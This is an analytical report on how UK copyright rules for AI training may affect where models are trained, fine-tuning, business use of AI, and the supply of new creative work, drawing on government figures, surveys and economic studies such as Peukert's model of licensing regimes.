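Peukert was more cautious in *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a report for the European Parliament. He wrote that studies of this kind struggle to separate the effect of copyright from other differences between countries. He put the advantage of countries with relevant exceptions at about 0.5% faster growth in research output, patents and new ventures. This does not contradict the earlier figures, which compare amounts rather than growth rates, but 38% sounds much more dramatic.

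The CCIA presented research showing that AI investment is more intensive in countries with flexible copyright law than in similar economies with stricter rules. The UK government noted that this does not prove the law caused the investment. Governments may also change the law because an already large technology industry asks them to. China fits the theory poorly, because it has the world's second-largest AI sector but no statutory exception for commercial training. The government also cited a 2018 study that linked strong intellectual property protection to more foreign investment, so correlations of this sort can support either side.

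### Where companies train large models

Copyright most clearly affects the training of general-purpose models, because training them requires so much protected text. The UK government knew of no frontier model (one of the most advanced) trained in a British data centre.

Copyright law alone might keep developers from training frontier models in Britain, but a broad exception might not be enough to attract them. Officials wrote that such an exception could in theory lead to a British frontier model, but that the country would also have to overcome other barriers such as energy costs.

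British companies developed about 11% of notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025, according to data from the research group Epoch AI cited by the government. British copyright law did not become stricter over this period, and Parliament slightly relaxed it in 2014. Existing restrictions could still have become more important as models began to need much more data. But Britain's share could also have fallen because American and Chinese companies had more money and computing power and produced far more models.

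The zero for 2025 needs careful interpretation because London-based Google DeepMind has produced frontier models and trained them abroad. The count presumably credits those models to another country.

DeepMind also shows that a company can put its researchers and its computers in different places. The UK government estimated that developing frontier models contributed about £2 billion to the British economy in 2024, although the training happened elsewhere. Researchers can usually design a model without copying protected works in Britain. A copyright exception might therefore attract data centres without adding many research jobs to those Britain already has.

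Peukert cites case studies of several large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, in which staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs, computer hardware for 47–65% and energy for 2–6%. Even if energy made up 6% of the cost, doubling its price would raise the total by only 6%. High energy prices would matter more to a company deciding where to build a data centre that will run for years, and the company would also need enough electricity and chips in one place. Access to computing power and investors may therefore influence where AI is built more than the energy bill for a single model.

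The same cost breakdown has no separate price for data. The UK government compared global sales of AI training datasets, £2.2 billion, with global AI investment of £197 billion in 2024. Dataset sales were about 1% of investment, but this share is low partly because developers have taken so much material without paying, so it is a poor guide to the cost of licensing everything.

In surveys, British start-ups cite money more often than law as a reason to move abroad. About one in three said they were considering a move, according to research by Tech Nation, a network for technology companies. More than 25% gave better funding or a larger market as the reason, and more than 10% gave the regulatory environment. If these are shares of the firms considering a move, only about 3% or 4% of all start-ups were thinking of leaving because of regulation. Copyright is only one part of regulation, and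 many firms that consider leaving will stay.

A survey of AI developers and investors for the CCIA concluded instead that keeping the present law would limit future investment. Investors know their own plans best, but those who want the law changed have a reason to say in a survey that they will invest more if it is, and they lose nothing if they later do not.

The example developer's main obstacle to training in London is copyright. The company could rent computers in Dublin or California while its 15 employees stayed in Britain. Britain would lose the company's spending on computing but keep its salaries. The assessment has no figures on how many small firms do this.

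### Fine-tuning and specialised models

British copyright law may matter more to companies that adapt existing models than to those that build general-purpose ones. Fine-tuning, the most common kind of training in Britain, requires much less computing power, so high energy prices and a shortage of chips are smaller obstacles, and access to data is a relatively larger one.

Good data can make a big difference in fine-tuning. Peukert cites a 2024 study of 310 fine-tuned models, most of which did better than their base models and outperformed GPT-4, then a leading model, on many tasks. A small British company with the right medical or legal texts could therefore build a useful product without competing with OpenAI on size.

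The best evidence of demand in Britain is a survey that the research company Public First conducted for Microsoft. It found that 19% of British firms already did some form of text and data mining. Of these, 74% (about 14% of all the firms) said that access to external data was essential, and 59% considered it more important than their own data.

That is a substantial share, but it does not show how many firms would benefit from an exception. External data includes official statistics, weather records and material a firm already licenses. A company that analyses share prices may depend completely on external data and still not need the right to copy novels. Microsoft also has an interest in the result, since it sells AI services.

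Of the firms that already mined data, 39% (about 7% of all firms) named legal risk as a barrier to using more AI. The UK government could not tell how much of this risk came from copyright. Some of it could come from data protection law, which covers the personal information in hospital records, for example, whatever the records' copyright status.

The government admitted that it needed more evidence on fine-tuning, and plans to use its next study of the AI sector to ask how copyright affects developers. The answers could be one of the most useful results of waiting if officials ask companies which works they wanted, whether they tried to buy a licence, and what they did instead.

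### Using AI

Strict British rules on training AI can exist alongside widespread use of AI, because a shop, for example, can use a chatbot to answer customers' questions without training one itself.

AI use has grown quickly. Surveys by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 25% of British businesses used at least one AI technology in December 2025, up from 16% in January. The figure was 43% in the creative industries, but software companies raised that average, since 56% of them used AI, compared with 12% of businesses in music and the performing and visual arts. Among all businesses that used AI, about 44% had bought ready-made software and 22% had developed their own.

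Few businesses said copyright was limiting their use of AI. In the ONS survey, 3% said that regulation was preventing or delaying their use of AI, and 37% of those, or about 1% of all businesses, named copyright risk. These businesses may have been worried about publishing an AI-generated picture that resembled someone else's, a problem that an exception for training would not solve.

The 1% figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends heavily on how the question was worded. In a separate survey by the science department, 28% of businesses said that regulation was preventing them from using AI, although they mentioned a lack of need and a lack of skills more often. If 37% of that group were also worried about copyright, the share would be about 10% of businesses instead of 1%. This is only a rough upper guess, since it combines two surveys that asked different questions.

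ACT, a trade body for small technology companies, found that nearly 60% of British and EU developers had delayed launches because of regulation, and more than a third had removed or reduced features. The UK government could not tell whether copyright had caused any of this. Developers in the EU also have to comply with the AI Act and data protection rules, so these figures are hard to apply to British copyright policy.

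The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, expected that requiring licences for all training would greatly reduce the use of AI. Another think tank, the Social Market Foundation, thought use would "continue apace regardless of the position the UK takes on copyright". The outcome depends largely on whether developers would withdraw models from Britain. The evidence better supports the Social Market Foundation's forecast under the present law, which does not require a licence for most models trained abroad.

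For most of the economy, using AI matters more than where companies train it. Peukert cites an estimate that Americans gain about $97 billion a year from AI beyond what they pay for it, while the industry earned about $7 billion. Users in a country that trains no frontier models can benefit in the same way. Copyright law could reduce that benefit by keeping models out or raising their price, but the surveys show little sign of this in Britain so far.

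### Would creators produce less?

Training also depends on a supply of new works, so a law that helps developers today could harm them later. The UK government cited a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang in which the effect of weaker copyright depends on how much data already exists. Weaker copyright improves AI models without discouraging creators when data is plentiful, but when data is scarce it reduces the incentive to make new works and eventually makes the models worse. Ministers cannot tell from the theory which situation Britain is in, and the answer may differ between English news articles and recordings of Welsh folk music.

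The government also cited *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) as a warning that permissive copyright law could reduce the supply of human-made content. The study examined a change in one marketplace's rules, not in copyright law. In December 2022, a large marketplace for stock images began to accept AI-generated pictures but continued to ban them in some categories because of legal concerns about brand names. Goldberg and Lam compared the categories that allowed AI-generated pictures with those that banned them, before and after the change.

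The number of active sellers rose by 88%, while the number of sellers not using AI fell by about 23%. Total sales rose by 39%. In a revised version, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), presented in May 2026, sales rose by 82%, the number of artists not using AI fell by 29%, and their output fell by 15%. The direction of the results is the same in both versions, but the estimated rise in sales more than doubled, so the exact numbers deserve caution.

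The study is good evidence that AI images compete with human ones and that buyers may benefit from the competition. But the marketplace only changed what people could sell, so the study does not show the effect of restricting what developers can train on. An artist who lost customers to AI images would have lost them whether or not the developer had paid for its training data. Goldberg and Lam thought their findings might support some compensation for creators, but did not calculate whether society gained or lost overall.

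*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found a similar effect on Pixiv, a website for anime and manga art. Illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool posted less after a well-known image generator launched. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic has to keep the same style from one picture to the next.

Two other studies that Peukert describes come closer to measuring the effect of training. He and his colleagues found that uploads to the photo site Unsplash fell by about 20% after it released pictures for commercial AI use. Another researcher found that output fell by 21% on a platform that used its contributors' material for training, but stayed stable on a comparison platform. Neither study could establish whether people feared losing income or simply disliked having their work used this way. The results may not show how people would respond to a British exception,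 because it would apply to everyone, whereas photographers can leave one website for another. Developers in California may also be using their pictures already.

Peukert built these findings into an economic model that compares four policies. In simplified form, the value of AI to its users is:

value = coverage × stock of works × freshnessᵐ

Coverage reflects how representative the available works are. Freshness is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that have gone out of date, up to a maximum of 1. The exponent *m* represents how much AI depends on fresh material. Suppose 5% of 100 million works go out of date each year, so creators need to produce 5 million new ones. If they produce only 4 million because nobody pays them, freshness falls to 0.8. The value of AI then drops by about 11% if *m* is 0.5, but by only 2% if *m* is 0.1.

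On his assumptions, a statutory licence usually does best, because developers can use everything and royalties pay for new works. Voluntary licensing can also work if negotiating costs are low. A broad exception without payment does worse. An exception with an opt-out, which the British government originally preferred, comes last because it leaves developers with fewer works to use without raising money for new ones.

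The ranking depends on how much creators respond to payment and on a regulator choosing a sensible royalty. Nobody has tested either for AI training. The model includes benefits to users, profits and royalties, but not the value of an author's freedom to refuse. Someone who thinks authors should have that freedom even when it makes AI less useful could accept the model's arithmetic and still reject a statutory licence.
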